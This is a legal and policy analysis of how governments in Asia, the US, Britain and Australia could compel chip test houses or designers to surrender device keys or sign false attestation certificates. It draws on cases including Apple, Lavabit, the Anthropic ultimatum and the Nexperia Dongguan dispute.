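Seized keys could also be held as evidence long after the plant would have deleted them. The plant would have deleted each key after 30 days, but a court case and its appeals can take years, and the chips may be in service throughout. The designer could revoke all 30,000 certificates, but only if it knew about the seizure. Under clause 39, the plant couldn't reveal a disclosure notice. ARTICLE 19 thinks the ban, on its face, would stop the plant from telling even its own lawyer.

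### Singapore's production orders and computer powers

Singapore's police can demand a test house's records by written order. Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code, reproduced in Lawplayer's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010 PART 4* (2010), lets an officer of at least sergeant's rank demand any document, thing or data that the officer considers "necessary or desirable" for an inquiry. The power overrides other laws on producing documents, so the plant can't refuse by citing a confidentiality statute. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$10,000, which is trivial for a test house, but the police can then search the premises if they expect the plant to keep refusing. Under section 35 they can also seize anything they suspect is evidence.

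The power over computers is broader. Section 39 lets police investigating an arrestable offence search a suspect computer and copy any data in it, according to Lawplayer's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010 s 39* (2010). Singapore Statutes Online's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010* (2010) defines an arrestable offence as one for which police may ordinarily arrest without a warrant. Officers may order whoever runs the machine, or is likely to know its password, to help them get in or keep other people out. Section 39 doesn't mention any other kind of help, so it can't make a plant sign a certificate.

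Singapore's police need the Public Prosecutor's authorisation to demand "decryption information". Lawplayer's *Criminal Procedure Code 2010 s 40* (2010) defines this as information, code or technology that helps turn encrypted data back into readable form. As in Malaysia, a key that only makes signatures falls outside the definition. But the police hardly need section 40 to get a signing key stored in an ordinary file, because the file is "data" under section 20 and they can copy it under section 39.

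Refusing a demand under section 40 carries up to three years in prison, or up to ten if the encrypted data contains evidence of certain serious offences. Offences under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, Singapore's export-control law, can count, but only if they carry at least five years. Under section 40, anyone who once had decryption information is also presumed to still have it, so a plant that has destroyed a decryption key needs good records showing that it did.

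Section 39 can also apply to a computer in another country. The Singapore Ministry of Law (2017) proposed this so that investigators could obtain evidence from computers such as cloud providers' servers. The police may enter a foreign computer if its owner consents, or if an investigative power gives them a way in, such as a password in a seized notebook or a live connection from a seized computer. A designer that keeps its CA in the United States to protect it from the plant's government therefore has to consider what the plant's login would let someone do there.

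### A key seizure in Singapore

In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The law minister said the servers had gone on to Malaysia.

Suppose a similar inquiry leads to a Singapore test house with better security than the one in Penang. The designer sends it device keys in encrypted files, which an HSM decrypts and writes straight into the chips. The CA is in the United States, and the plant can request certificates through an account.

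The investigation could go as follows:

1. A sergeant orders the plant to produce its shipping records, its certificate list and the encrypted files. The plant complies, and the files are unreadable.
2. The Public Prosecutor authorises the police to demand the key that decrypts them, which exists only inside the HSM. The engineers must give "reasonable technical and other assistance". If the HSM has a backup function that can export the key, they would probably have to use it. If it has no such function, they have nothing to hand over.
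3. The police seize a workstation that is logged in to the American CA, and suspect that the CA's server holds evidence. They may use the connection to copy whatever the plant's account can see.

If the plant's account can only send requests and read its own certificates, the police would get public information. If the designer gave the plant an administrator's account for convenience, the police might get records for every factory that uses the CA. An officer could also use that account to have false certificates signed, but section 39 covers searching and copying and wouldn't authorise that.

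Singapore Customs could run some of this inquiry itself. Its authorised officers may use section 39 in export-control cases, but Lawplayer's text doesn't extend section 40 to them, so the police would have to demand decryption.

The designer is much more likely to hear about this inquiry than about the one in Penang, because none of these sections forbids a company to tell its customers about an order. After a search, the police must sign a list of what they seized and give the occupier a copy. The list might not mention files that they only copied, so the plant should keep its own record. If the plant obeys in good faith, the sections on production, computers and decryption protect it from liability, so the designer probably couldn't recover its losses from the plant. If the police got the keys, the risks of their holding them would be much the same as in Penang.

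### Ministerial directions and emergencies

Singapore's broadest power to make a company do something new is section 23 of the Cybersecurity Act. Singapore Statutes Online's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2018) gives the current text, including amendments that took effect in October 2025. A minister may direct "any person or organisation" to take measures against a threat to computers when necessary to counter a serious and imminent threat to an essential service or to interests such as national security or the economy. The direction overrides contracts and other laws. Anyone who disobeys without a reasonable excuse faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$50,000.

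A smuggling ring doesn't threaten a computer, so the minister couldn't properly use section 23 to help investigate the ring. But if hackers were attacking rented GPUs, the minister might direct a test house to give a decoy machine a genuine-looking identity so that investigators could watch the attackers use it. The section doesn't mention false identities, but its list of possible measures is expressly open-ended. A designer could argue that such a measure isn't "necessary" because the designer could set up the decoy itself.

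No court approves a direction beforehand. CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, notes that a company can seek judicial review of directions to telecoms operators under a different law, on grounds of illegality, irrationality or procedural impropriety. A test house could presumably use the same grounds. Section 23 restricts what officials can do with the information they receive. They may use it against computer threats and pass evidence of crimes to the police, but otherwise they generally need permission from the company that supplied it or a legal requirement to disclose it.

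Singapore's Requisition of Resources Act lets the government take over private property for defence and public safety. In peacetime, the government mainly uses it to practise calling up civilian vehicles and ships. In a crisis, the government could take provisioning equipment, but it would have difficulty using an HSM without its passwords.

Singapore's Internal Security Act allows detention without trial for renewable periods of up to two years. The Act does not empower officials to direct a factory, but a manager who knew about the detention power might be slower to refuse an official. Singapore has also used the Act against people who helped foreign states, including Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean it detained in 2021 after he had served a prison sentence in the United States for working for Chinese intelligence. An engineer in Singapore would have to consider the risk of detention if a foreign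 intelligence service asked for keys.

The table compares the main powers. For Malaysia it includes the Cybercrimes Bill, whose powers apply only once the bill is in force.

| Kind of order | Legal basis | Who issues it | Court oversight | Secrecy | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, Malaysia | Cybercrimes Bill, clause 39 | Authorised officer | None beforehand | Plant may not reveal the notice | Up to RM1 million |
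| Disclosure, Singapore | Criminal Procedure Code, section 20 | Police sergeant or authorised officer | None beforehand | None in the section | Company: up to S$10,000 |
| Access, Malaysia | Section 116B; Cybercrimes Bill, clause 36 | Police inspector; authorised officer under the bill | Magistrate's warrant, with wide exceptions in the bill | Official Secrets Act, if classified | Under the bill, up to RM100,000 and three years |
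| Access, Singapore | Criminal Procedure Code, sections 39 and 40 | Police; Public Prosecutor authorises decryption demands | None beforehand | None in the sections | Decryption: up to S$10,000 and three years, or more in serious cases |
| Requisition, Malaysia | National Security Council Act | Security forces in a declared area | None beforehand | Official Secrets Act, if classified | Disobedience is an offence |
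| Requisition, Singapore | Requisition of Resources Act | Government | None beforehand | Depends on the case | Disobedience is an offence |
| Assistance, Malaysia | Cybercrimes Bill, for service providers | Authorised officer | None for most notices | Requests for interception are confidential | Up to RM1 million and ten years |
| Assistance, Singapore | Cybersecurity Act, section 23 | Minister | Judicial review afterwards | None on the plant in the section | Up to S$50,000 and ten years |

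### Foreign pressure on governments and owners

American pressure on Malaysia is mostly about stopping smuggling. In March 2025 the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. The permit rule followed in July, soon after reports that the United States was drafting limits on AI chip sales to Malaysia. Trustworthy chip identities help the United States with export control, so it is unlikely to ask Malaysia to forge them. But its pressure makes it more likely that police will visit test houses and copy their servers.

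Police could then share the copies abroad. Rahmat Lim & Partners note that the Cybercrimes Bill aligns Malaysian law with the Budapest Convention and the United Nations convention on cybercrime, both of which provide for cooperation between countries. If American prosecutors asked for the Penang server as evidence, Malaysia might send a complete copy, which would give another government control of the device keys. Any UN member can join the UN convention, so Beijing could make a similar request. Malaysia could refuse, but the plant's customers might never learn of the request.

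A foreign government could also provide the reason for an inquiry. Suppose a Chinese company complained to Malaysian police that counterfeit accelerators with Penang certificates had reached its Malaysian subsidiary. The police would have good grounds to copy the plant's records, and the company could then seek access to the evidence as the victim. The officers might act honestly throughout. The company would still need a court or an official to release the keys, so the designer could object if it knew about the case.

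Pressure on a plant's owner bypasses the host government, but Malaysian law gives some protection against it. Malaysia's Computer Crimes Act makes it an offence to give a password or other means of access to a computer to someone who isn't authorised to receive it, punishable by up to three years in prison. The Cybercrimes Bill raises the maximum to five years. A manager at the Chinese-controlled joint venture in Penang could cite this law if the parent company asked for the HSM's passwords. But the plant's management normally decides who is authorised. If the Chinese majority on the board approved an engineer from the parent, giving that engineer the passwords might be legal. A contract that lets only the designer authorise people would close that gap.

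The forgery offence is harder to avoid, because the parent company has no authority to vouch for chips the designer rejected. The bill also covers acts abroad that involve a computer in Malaysia, so it could apply to someone in China who signed false certificates through a remote connection to Penang. Zahid told Parliament that Malaysia would seek extradition where the legal requirements allowed, according to *Malaysians Allowed To Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals Overseas* (2026). China doesn't extradite its own citizens, so the law would deter the staff in Penang much more than the person instructing them.

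Taiwanese ownership of a Singapore plant, such as KYEC's, currently adds little risk, since Taiwan's peacetime laws barely apply to test houses even in Taiwan. A Chinese seizure of Taiwan would immediately raise that risk. Whoever controlled the parent company could try to replace the Singapore managers or demand their records, and the parent might already have remote access to the test systems. Under the Significant Investments Review Act 2024, Singapore's government can control changes of ownership at companies it has designated as critical to national security, and in some cases put them under special administration. A buyer would need to know whether Singapore had designated the plant, and a designer could cut the parent's remote access without waiting for the government.

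Nexperia moved work to its Malaysian plant after the 2025 dispute over its plant in China. But a chip designer that moved work to a Chinese-owned plant in Malaysia would still be exposed to pressure from the Chinese government through the plant's owner.

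## Orders for technical help in the United States, Britain and Australia

An officer in Suzhou or Singapore who wanted an engineer to sign something false would have to rely on general legal terms such as "assistance" or "measures". The United States, Britain and Australia have dealt more openly with whether a government can make a company build or sign something new, mostly in disputes about encrypted phones and messages. American law applies directly to the wafers TSMC makes in Arizona and to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD. An order to a designer could do far more damage than one to a factory.

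### The iPhone order and the Lavabit keys

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The FBI couldn't try every passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The order told Apple to write a version of its operating system without that limit and to sign it, since an iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction.

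The order to Apple is the closest public precedent for ordering someone to sign a false device certificate. Apple's signature would have certified to the phone that Apple approved the code, even though Apple objected to writing it. Its lawyers argued that forcing a company to write and sign software was compelled speech, which the US Constitution restricts. They also said the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, which they called an unreasonable burden under a test the Supreme Court set in a 1977 case involving a telephone company.

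No appeal court considered these arguments. The day before the main hearing in March, the government asked for a delay, and a week later it said it had got into the phone with outside help. The judge then cancelled the order. A few weeks before the hearing, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request in a drug case, reasoning that courts couldn't use the act to grant a power that Congress had discussed but not granted. Neither decision binds other courts.

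The government had more success in a case where the key it wanted already existed. Lavabit was a small Texas email company whose users included Edward Snowden, the intelligence contractor who leaked American surveillance secrets. In 2013 the FBI got an order to record who one user was writing to. When the company's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, a judge ordered him to hand over the private keys that protected the connections of all of its roughly 400,000 customers. Levison supplied them as 11 pages of tiny print, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He did so after two days, then closed the company.

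An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, but only because Levison had raised his main objections too late. It didn't decide whether investigators may demand a key that exposes every user when they are interested in only one. A gag order had also prevented Levison from telling his customers why the service closed. Once the court papers became public, the CA that had issued Lavabit's certificate revoked it.

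### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of their other work when national defence requires it. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, until the end of the week to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reported that officials warned they might otherwise invoke the act. That could have meant making Anthropic adapt its model to remove safety limits, which is quite different from prioritising government orders.

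Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that officials had never used the Defense Production Act "to compel a company to produce a product that it's deemed unsafe". Anthropic refused the demand, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its tools. According to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*, an attempt to force the removal of safeguards would almost certainly have led to a major court fight. Trump did invoke the act in June, to let munitions makers cooperate under voluntary agreements (Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*).

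The threat to Anthropic shows that some officials read the act as giving the government power over how a product works, and no court has had to decide whether they are right. On the traditional reading, the government could have its own order for AI chips filled first in Arizona, but it would get real chips with real identities. The Commerce Department's rules also normally let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and no plant supplies certificates for chips that don't exist.

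### Who must help with surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government order companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. A company given such a directive had to provide all the "information, facilities, or assistance necessary".

The duty applied to "electronic communication service providers". The term covers phone companies, email services and companies that sell computing power to the public, so an American cloud company renting out GPUs was always covered. In April 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to transmit or store communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists the exceptions as public accommodation, dwellings,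 community facilities and places that serve food. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations".

A test house fits this definition surprisingly well. It sells a service, its servers store email, and the network equipment it tests may one day carry other people's messages. But a directive can demand help only with collecting communications, so it couldn't lawfully be used to make diverted chips look legitimate. It might support a demand for the identity key of a particular GPU if the agencies wanted to impersonate the machine that a foreign target was sending data to. No public ruling has read the section that broadly.

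Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Existing directives remain in force until they expire, and the surveillance court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In March the court reportedly approved a year of collection, and the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)).

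Supporters in both parties want to restore the section through the annual defence bill, which is also meant to include the Chip Security Act. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, points out that this would pre-empt the new Democratic majority, which would probably reform the programme. Negotiators hadn't settled the matter by 18 November. One bill before Congress would narrow the definition of who must assist, and another would extend the section unchanged.

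If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target. Those orders can also require technical help from a "specified person" who serves the target, so the government would keep a narrower version of the power.

### What an order could get from a plant in Arizona

An order to TSMC's Arizona foundry could obtain wafers and records, but normally not device keys. Amkor's packaging and test plant in Arizona, where construction began in October 2025, will be the more sensitive American site if chips receive their identities there.

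Suppose the FBI wants the keys of 40 GPUs that it believes a smuggler bought, and such a test house still has those keys on file. Investigators could use a grand jury subpoena or a search warrant, the same tools they tried on Lavabit, and the plant would very probably lose. It would have a stronger case than Lavabit's owner, Levison, did for limiting the order to those 40 keys, because he had only a handful of keys and each protected all of Lavabit's users.

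Second, the FBI wants the plant to sign certificates for decoy devices that agents will sell to the smuggler's customers. The All Writs Act could apply because the order would assist an existing criminal case. The plant could not use Apple's argument about burden, since an operator can sign a certificate in seconds. It would have to argue that it has no connection to the crime, that a false signature is compelled speech, and that the certificates would deceive innocent people as well as smugglers. A judge could rule either way. In practice, the FBI would probably ask the designer first, and the designer might agree.

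Nothing in these American statutes plainly allows an official to demand false identities for some wider purpose when there is no case before a court and no foreign target.

### Britain's notices to Apple

Britain has an explicit power that the United States lacks. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which Liberty (2026), a civil-liberties group, describes as a secret order to change a service so that the state can use its surveillance powers on it. A senior judge must approve the notice, the company may not reveal it without permission, and the government can enforce it in court. The notice only creates the capability, and officials need a separate warrant to obtain anyone's data.

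The Home Office gave Apple such a notice in January 2025. It required Apple to "remove electronic protection where practicable" from data in its cloud backups, and it applied to users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. Those terms come from a ruling of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal was working from "assumed facts" so that lawyers could argue in public about an order the government wouldn't admit existed.

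Apple didn't build the access. In February 2025 it stopped offering British users Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts backups so that even Apple can't read them, and in March it challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the names of the parties secret. The judges refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), saying that holding a hearing without revealing that it was taking place would have been "a truly extraordinary step". Five members of the US Congress had also written to the tribunal seeking permission for the alleged notice to be discussed with Congress. The tribunal replied that it had no power to grant that.

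At first, American pressure achieved more than Apple's lawsuit. Trump compared the demand to something "you hear about with China", and in August 2025 his director of national intelligence announced that Britain had backed down. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case in October. But the Home Office issued a second notice, limited to users in Britain, which Apple also challenged, according to Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*.

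On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had given Apple a notice. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. The notice remains in force, but its exact wording is still secret. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that Advanced Data Protection is still unavailable in Britain.

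The tribunal expects to decide in 2027 whether the notice is lawful. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists Apple's five grounds for challenging it, two of which would matter to a chip designer. Apple argues that Britain can't order interception outside its territory, and that the act doesn't let the government dictate which security features a company offers. If Apple loses the second argument, a minister might be able to tell any company the act covers to weaken a product's security.

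The act covers telecommunications and postal operators, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary test house in Britain, but it might well cover a British cloud company that rents out GPUs. If a hospital used confidential computing on such a company's GPUs, the company couldn't read the hospital's data. The Home Office would then need help from the chip's designer, and would have to argue that the designer's online services for checking chips make it a telecommunications operator. That argument seems strained, but the act defines telecommunications services broadly enough to make it possible.

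Apple withdrew a feature in one country rather than secretly break it, and users could see that it was gone. A chip designer could likewise stop offering attestation in a country that demanded false identities. But the public learned why Apple withdrew the feature only because someone told the *Washington Post*.

### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia passed its assistance law in December 2018. Agencies can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use abilities it already has, or, with the approval of two ministers, order it to build new ones. The law covers a much wider range of companies than Britain's, including those that make or supply components for equipment likely to connect to a network in Australia. Nvidia probably qualifies, and a test house in Penang that finishes its chips might too, though Australia would have trouble enforcing an order there.

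Australian law forbids agencies from making a company build a "systemic weakness", which it defines as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person doesn't count unless it is likely to endanger other people's information.

The ban would cover an order to copy a facility CA's key, because whoever had the key could forge identities for any chip of that type. It would also cover a provisioning step that copies every new key. An order for the identity key of the single GPU that a suspect rents could be lawful. This is harder to judge if the GPU also serves other customers, or if extracting one key requires building a tool that works on all of them. Apple raised this last problem in 2016, when it argued that software built to unlock the San Bernardino phone could also unlock other iPhones.

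The Australian law is also unusual in that it addresses lying. A company may have to help conceal a covert operation, but that help excludes "making a false or misleading statement" and "engaging in dishonest conduct". A plant could cite this exclusion if an agency told it to deny to an auditor that anyone had copied its keys. It could perhaps also cite the exclusion if told to sign a false certificate, but an agency would reply that the certificate is a means of access and the exclusion covers only concealment.

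Under Australia's law, companies can ask for a technical expert and a former judge to assess an order to build something new. When the law passed, a company that refused an order could be fined about A$10 million. Official reports from the early years showed that agencies mostly used voluntary requests, and no Australian court has publicly ruled on what counts as a systemic weakness. Australia has no factory for advanced AI chips, so the law matters chiefly as a model for other countries and because it gives the government power over chip designers that sell there.

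### Why an order to the designer matters more

The main limits on what a compelled plant can do, such as a certificate authority abroad that can refuse its requests, depend on someone outside the plant. They fail if a government compels the chip designer, because the designer operates them.

NVIDIA keeps the CA above its switch-tray factories at its headquarters in California. With an order to that office, officials could obtain much more than they could from any plant:

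- A new CA. It would chain up to the real root, and could sign forged identities anywhere and in any number without a factory taking part.
- A false answer about revocation. The designer's online service could keep vouching for a certificate that should have been cancelled.
- A doctored list of approved measurements. Adding one more value to the list would make altered firmware look sound.
- Signed firmware. A GPU accepts code that carries its designer's signature, as an iPhone does. Altered firmware might leak data from a chip whose identity is completely genuine.

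None of this would change a factory's records. An auditor who reconciled every die and certificate at the Penang plant would find no discrepancies, because it would all have happened elsewhere.

Moving final test from Penang to Arizona would therefore change very little for a German company worried mainly about American intelligence, because whoever controlled the root in California could forge an identity for a chip tested in either place. A company that trusts the United States and worries about Beijing has much more reason to care where its chips got their keys. The same question arises about other governments when the chip designer is based elsewhere, as Britain's Graphcore is.

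American officials would have the same legal difficulties with a chip designer as with a plant, and perhaps more, since a rich company can afford to fight. Forcing a designer to help would also damage a system that American export controls are coming to depend on. But Nvidia needs Washington's permission to sell advanced chips to China, and an official deciding on a licence can make a persuasive request without the All Writs Act. Agencies also have covert methods that require no order.

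### China's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it called backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed to meet American export limits on sales to China. The regulator mentioned calls in the US Congress for advanced chips to have tracking features, and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told the company to explain itself and submit documents.

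Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". A few days later its security chief wrote that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and argued that building in such features would help hackers.

The regulator published no technical evidence, and no independent researcher has publicly shown a backdoor in the H20. The regulator's timing also invites suspicion, since Washington had just allowed sales of the chip to resume and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. But the company's denial is no stronger as evidence, because outsiders can't inspect most of the H20's firmware and an American company under a secret order might have to issue the same denial.

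Participants in the dispute also confused location checks with remote control. Nvidia was developing software to check a chip's location by timing signals. TRT World reported that customers would install it themselves as an optional update, and that Nvidia firmly denied it could give the United States access to secure systems. Such software can report a chip's location without letting anyone operate the chip. If it runs on the customer's own server, the customer can remove it.

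Beijing had better grounds for doubting that the checks would stay optional. Nvidia now plans to make its monitoring tool compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, and the Chip Security Act may go further. Neither measure is a backdoor. But whether or not anyone had tampered with the H20, a Chinese data centre that accepted the chips would have to trust an American company, subject to American orders, to sign their firmware and say which ones are genuine.

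## What past cases show about states using factories and certificate issuers

There is no widely known public case of a government ordering a chip factory or test house to forge chip identities, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. An engineer in Suzhou who described such an order would risk detention, and secrecy rules could silence companies in several other countries too. States have also had little time to try it. The H100, Nvidia's first data-centre GPU to support attestation, reached customers only in 2022, and until recently hardly anyone outside confidential computing checked attestation reports.

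Other industries supply partial precedents. A European chip company lost its main test plant during a dispute between two governments. Officials have interfered with the certificates that websites use. Intelligence agencies have stolen keys from a SIM card maker and secretly owned a company that made cipher machines.

### How Nexperia lost its Dongguan plant

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors. Carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle, and they contain no secret keys. The company makes its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its shipments used to come from a packaging and test plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, bought Nexperia in 2019.

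The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, a register of foreign firms that face export restrictions, in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it extended those restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed firm, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act.

The act dates from 1952, and no minister had used it before. It lets ministers order owners to keep goods available in preparation for an emergency. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, found that the text sets no other criteria for using the power, which seems to give the minister wide discretion. Karremans told parliament that he could block or reverse company decisions, although the act's provisions don't explain that power. For a year, Nexperia needed his permission to change its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff. He said the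 chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, had been improperly moving production capacity, money and technology to a foreign company.

The state took no shares and ran no plant, and normal production could continue, although newspapers called the order a seizure. According to Wingtech's account in Yicai Global's *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech’s Control of Dutch Unit*, the order covered Nexperia's 30 entities around the world. This means it formally protected the Dongguan plant too, but the minister had no means of enforcing it there.

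Three Nexperia executives went to court on 1 October. Six days later the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run, suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. The judges saw signs of a conflict of interest, including very large wafer orders that Nexperia had placed with a struggling Chinese company in which Zhang had a stake. The Dutch government said in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) that the court had acted independently of the minister. The two measures must have looked like one to the Chinese government, since both reduced a Chinese owner's power within about a week.

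China's commerce ministry responded by forbidding Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors to export certain products. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) dates the ban to 4 October, while Taylor Wessing gives 14 October, the day Nexperia disclosed it. Both the ban and the Dutch order restricted what a company could do with its existing products and property, and neither required a plant to make anything.

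On 18 October, Nexperia's Chinese unit told its employees on WeChat to follow only the unit's instructions, not those of the Dutch head office (Caixin's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025)). Staff could refuse outside orders that the Chinese company's legal representative hadn't authorised, even if they arrived through the firm's Outlook or Teams accounts, and refusing would not count as a breach of discipline (The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*).

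In another *Update on company developments* (2025), on 5 November, the Dutch head office accused the Chinese managers of refusing to pay for wafers, opening unauthorised bank accounts, telling customers to pay into them, and misappropriating the company seals. In China a company's official seal has much the same role as a director's signature elsewhere, and whoever holds it can usually sign contracts in the company's name. Losing the seals was therefore the closest parallel in this dispute to losing a signing key, because head office could no longer stop the plant from producing company documents that looked valid.

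Nexperia suspended direct wafer supplies to Dongguan in late October. In March, it said that its Chinese unit had moved more than 100 computers and other devices needed for production onto a separate network and removed hard disks from company laptops (Nexperia, 2026). In the same statement, it denied cutting the unit off from Nexperia's computer systems. It admitted to "protective IT measures" but said that these had not locked any manufacturing systems.

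### The Chinese unit's account

Nexperia China gave a different account in an October letter to customers. It described itself as a company rooted in China that operates independently under Chinese law, and accused the Dutch management of interfering in its work and spreading false information. It assured customers that its products still met Nexperia's internal standards and were rigorously inspected before shipment, and promised to tell them before any change to its processes or technical standards (SemiMedia's *Nexperia China affirms autonomous operation, emphasises supply chain commitment* (2025)).

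The Chinese unit also rejected the claim about unpaid wafers. *China's Nexperia rebukes Dutch firm's supply halt* (Cheng, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the unit calling the allegation "completely fabricated". The unit said the Dutch company owed the Dongguan plant about 1 billion yuan ($140 million) and had stopped deliveries without good reason from 26 October. Both debts could exist, since the two companies supplied each other. The unit's notice to staff implicitly gives its answer on the seals, since it treats the legal representative of the Chinese company as the only person who can authorise instructions. Chinese law gives that person wide authority to act for a company, though the Dutch parent would say it had the right to choose who held the post.

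Wingtech says that Dutch officials and court-appointed managers have discriminated against a Chinese investor. Zhang's lawyers portrayed him as a successful businessman leading Nexperia through geopolitical turmoil, and said the minister's order had taken Wingtech by surprise (The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*). But in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation after finding that the company had handled a conflict of interest "without due care". The investigation has not yet established whether anyone mismanaged Nexperia.

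Courts in Amsterdam have mostly sided with the Dutch management, while a court in Dongguan has granted Wingtech's requests to freeze assets. Most of these decisions are provisional. But the two sides largely agree on what matters to a chip buyer, which is who controlled the Dongguan plant. Both say that from October 2025 it took its instructions from people in China and not from Nijmegen.

### The warning about week 42

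In a letter dated 3 November 2025, Nexperia told customers it could no longer guarantee the quality or authenticity of chips from Dongguan "with a week code of 42 and after", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Week 42 began on 13 October. The Dutch press had reported a more general warning on 22 October (IO+'s *Warning from Nexperia* (2025)).

Nexperia argued that it could no longer see the manufacturing process, so it couldn't vouch for the resulting chips. It didn't claim to have found a fake, and a chip made on 14 October might have been identical to one from the week before.

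The warning also had a practical weakness, because packaging plants usually print the code on the finished parts. A plant that wanted to evade the cut-off could have printed "41" on later products. Nobody has accused Dongguan of doing this. Backdated device certificates would get round a designer's cut-off in the same way.

Nexperia's customers could still run physical and electrical tests, such as a carmaker measuring whether a transistor handles the right current, but someone checking an AI chip from another country has only the certificate chain.

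### Moving the work to Malaysia

Nexperia began to replace Dongguan while governments were easing the dispute. China had agreed to let exports resume after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order, but the court's measures stayed in force.

On 17 December Nexperia notified customers that its plant in Seremban, Malaysia, would assemble and test products it had been making in Dongguan. Shipments were to start on 18 January. Packing labels would show the assembly site, so a careful buyer could tell where a part came from, but customers had very little say in the change. Nexperia's *Product Change Notification CN-202512015F* (2025) gave them five working days to object, and those who rejected the change risked having their open orders cancelled.

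The Dutch newspaper NRC later visited Seremban and found trucks delivering machinery and about 50 new recruits a day coming to sign contracts, according to 凤凰网's *中国安世独立后，荷兰安世如何填补70%产能缺口？* (2026). Nexperia was spending €300 million to double the plant's capacity and planned to add 1,000 workers to the 3,300 it had in June. It has also expanded in the Philippines, and in September 2026 it announced a partnership with India's Tata Electronics for wafers, assembly and testing (IO+'s *Nexperia builds new production chain in India* (2026)).

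The Seremban plant belongs to the same Chinese-owned group as the Dongguan plant, but its staff kept following head office in Nijmegen, and the Dutch court had stopped Wingtech from using its votes to change that. Plants in China followed the Chinese managers, while plants elsewhere stayed with head office. One dispute can't establish a rule, but here a plant's location was a better predictor than its ultimate owner of which managers its staff would follow.

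### Two companies called Nexperia

By late 2026 the group was effectively two businesses. The head of Nexperia China told Yicai that it had replaced the European wafers with Chinese ones, begun trial production in July and August, and expected to have a complete domestic supply chain for its three main product lines by the end of the year. In November its chief executive, John Chang, said the local chain ran from design to manufacture, although the unit was still moving existing products onto it (ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026)). Its Wuxi plant was also trial-producing models that normally come from Malaysia and the Philippines. A Nexperia part could therefore come from either of two supply chains, and the Dutch company can vouch for only one.

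In August a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, and on 2 November it barred six parties from selling shares in the company or disposing of certain intellectual property. Nexperia had meanwhile sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units in Amsterdam. Wingtech says the claim is for $2 billion and rejects it (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

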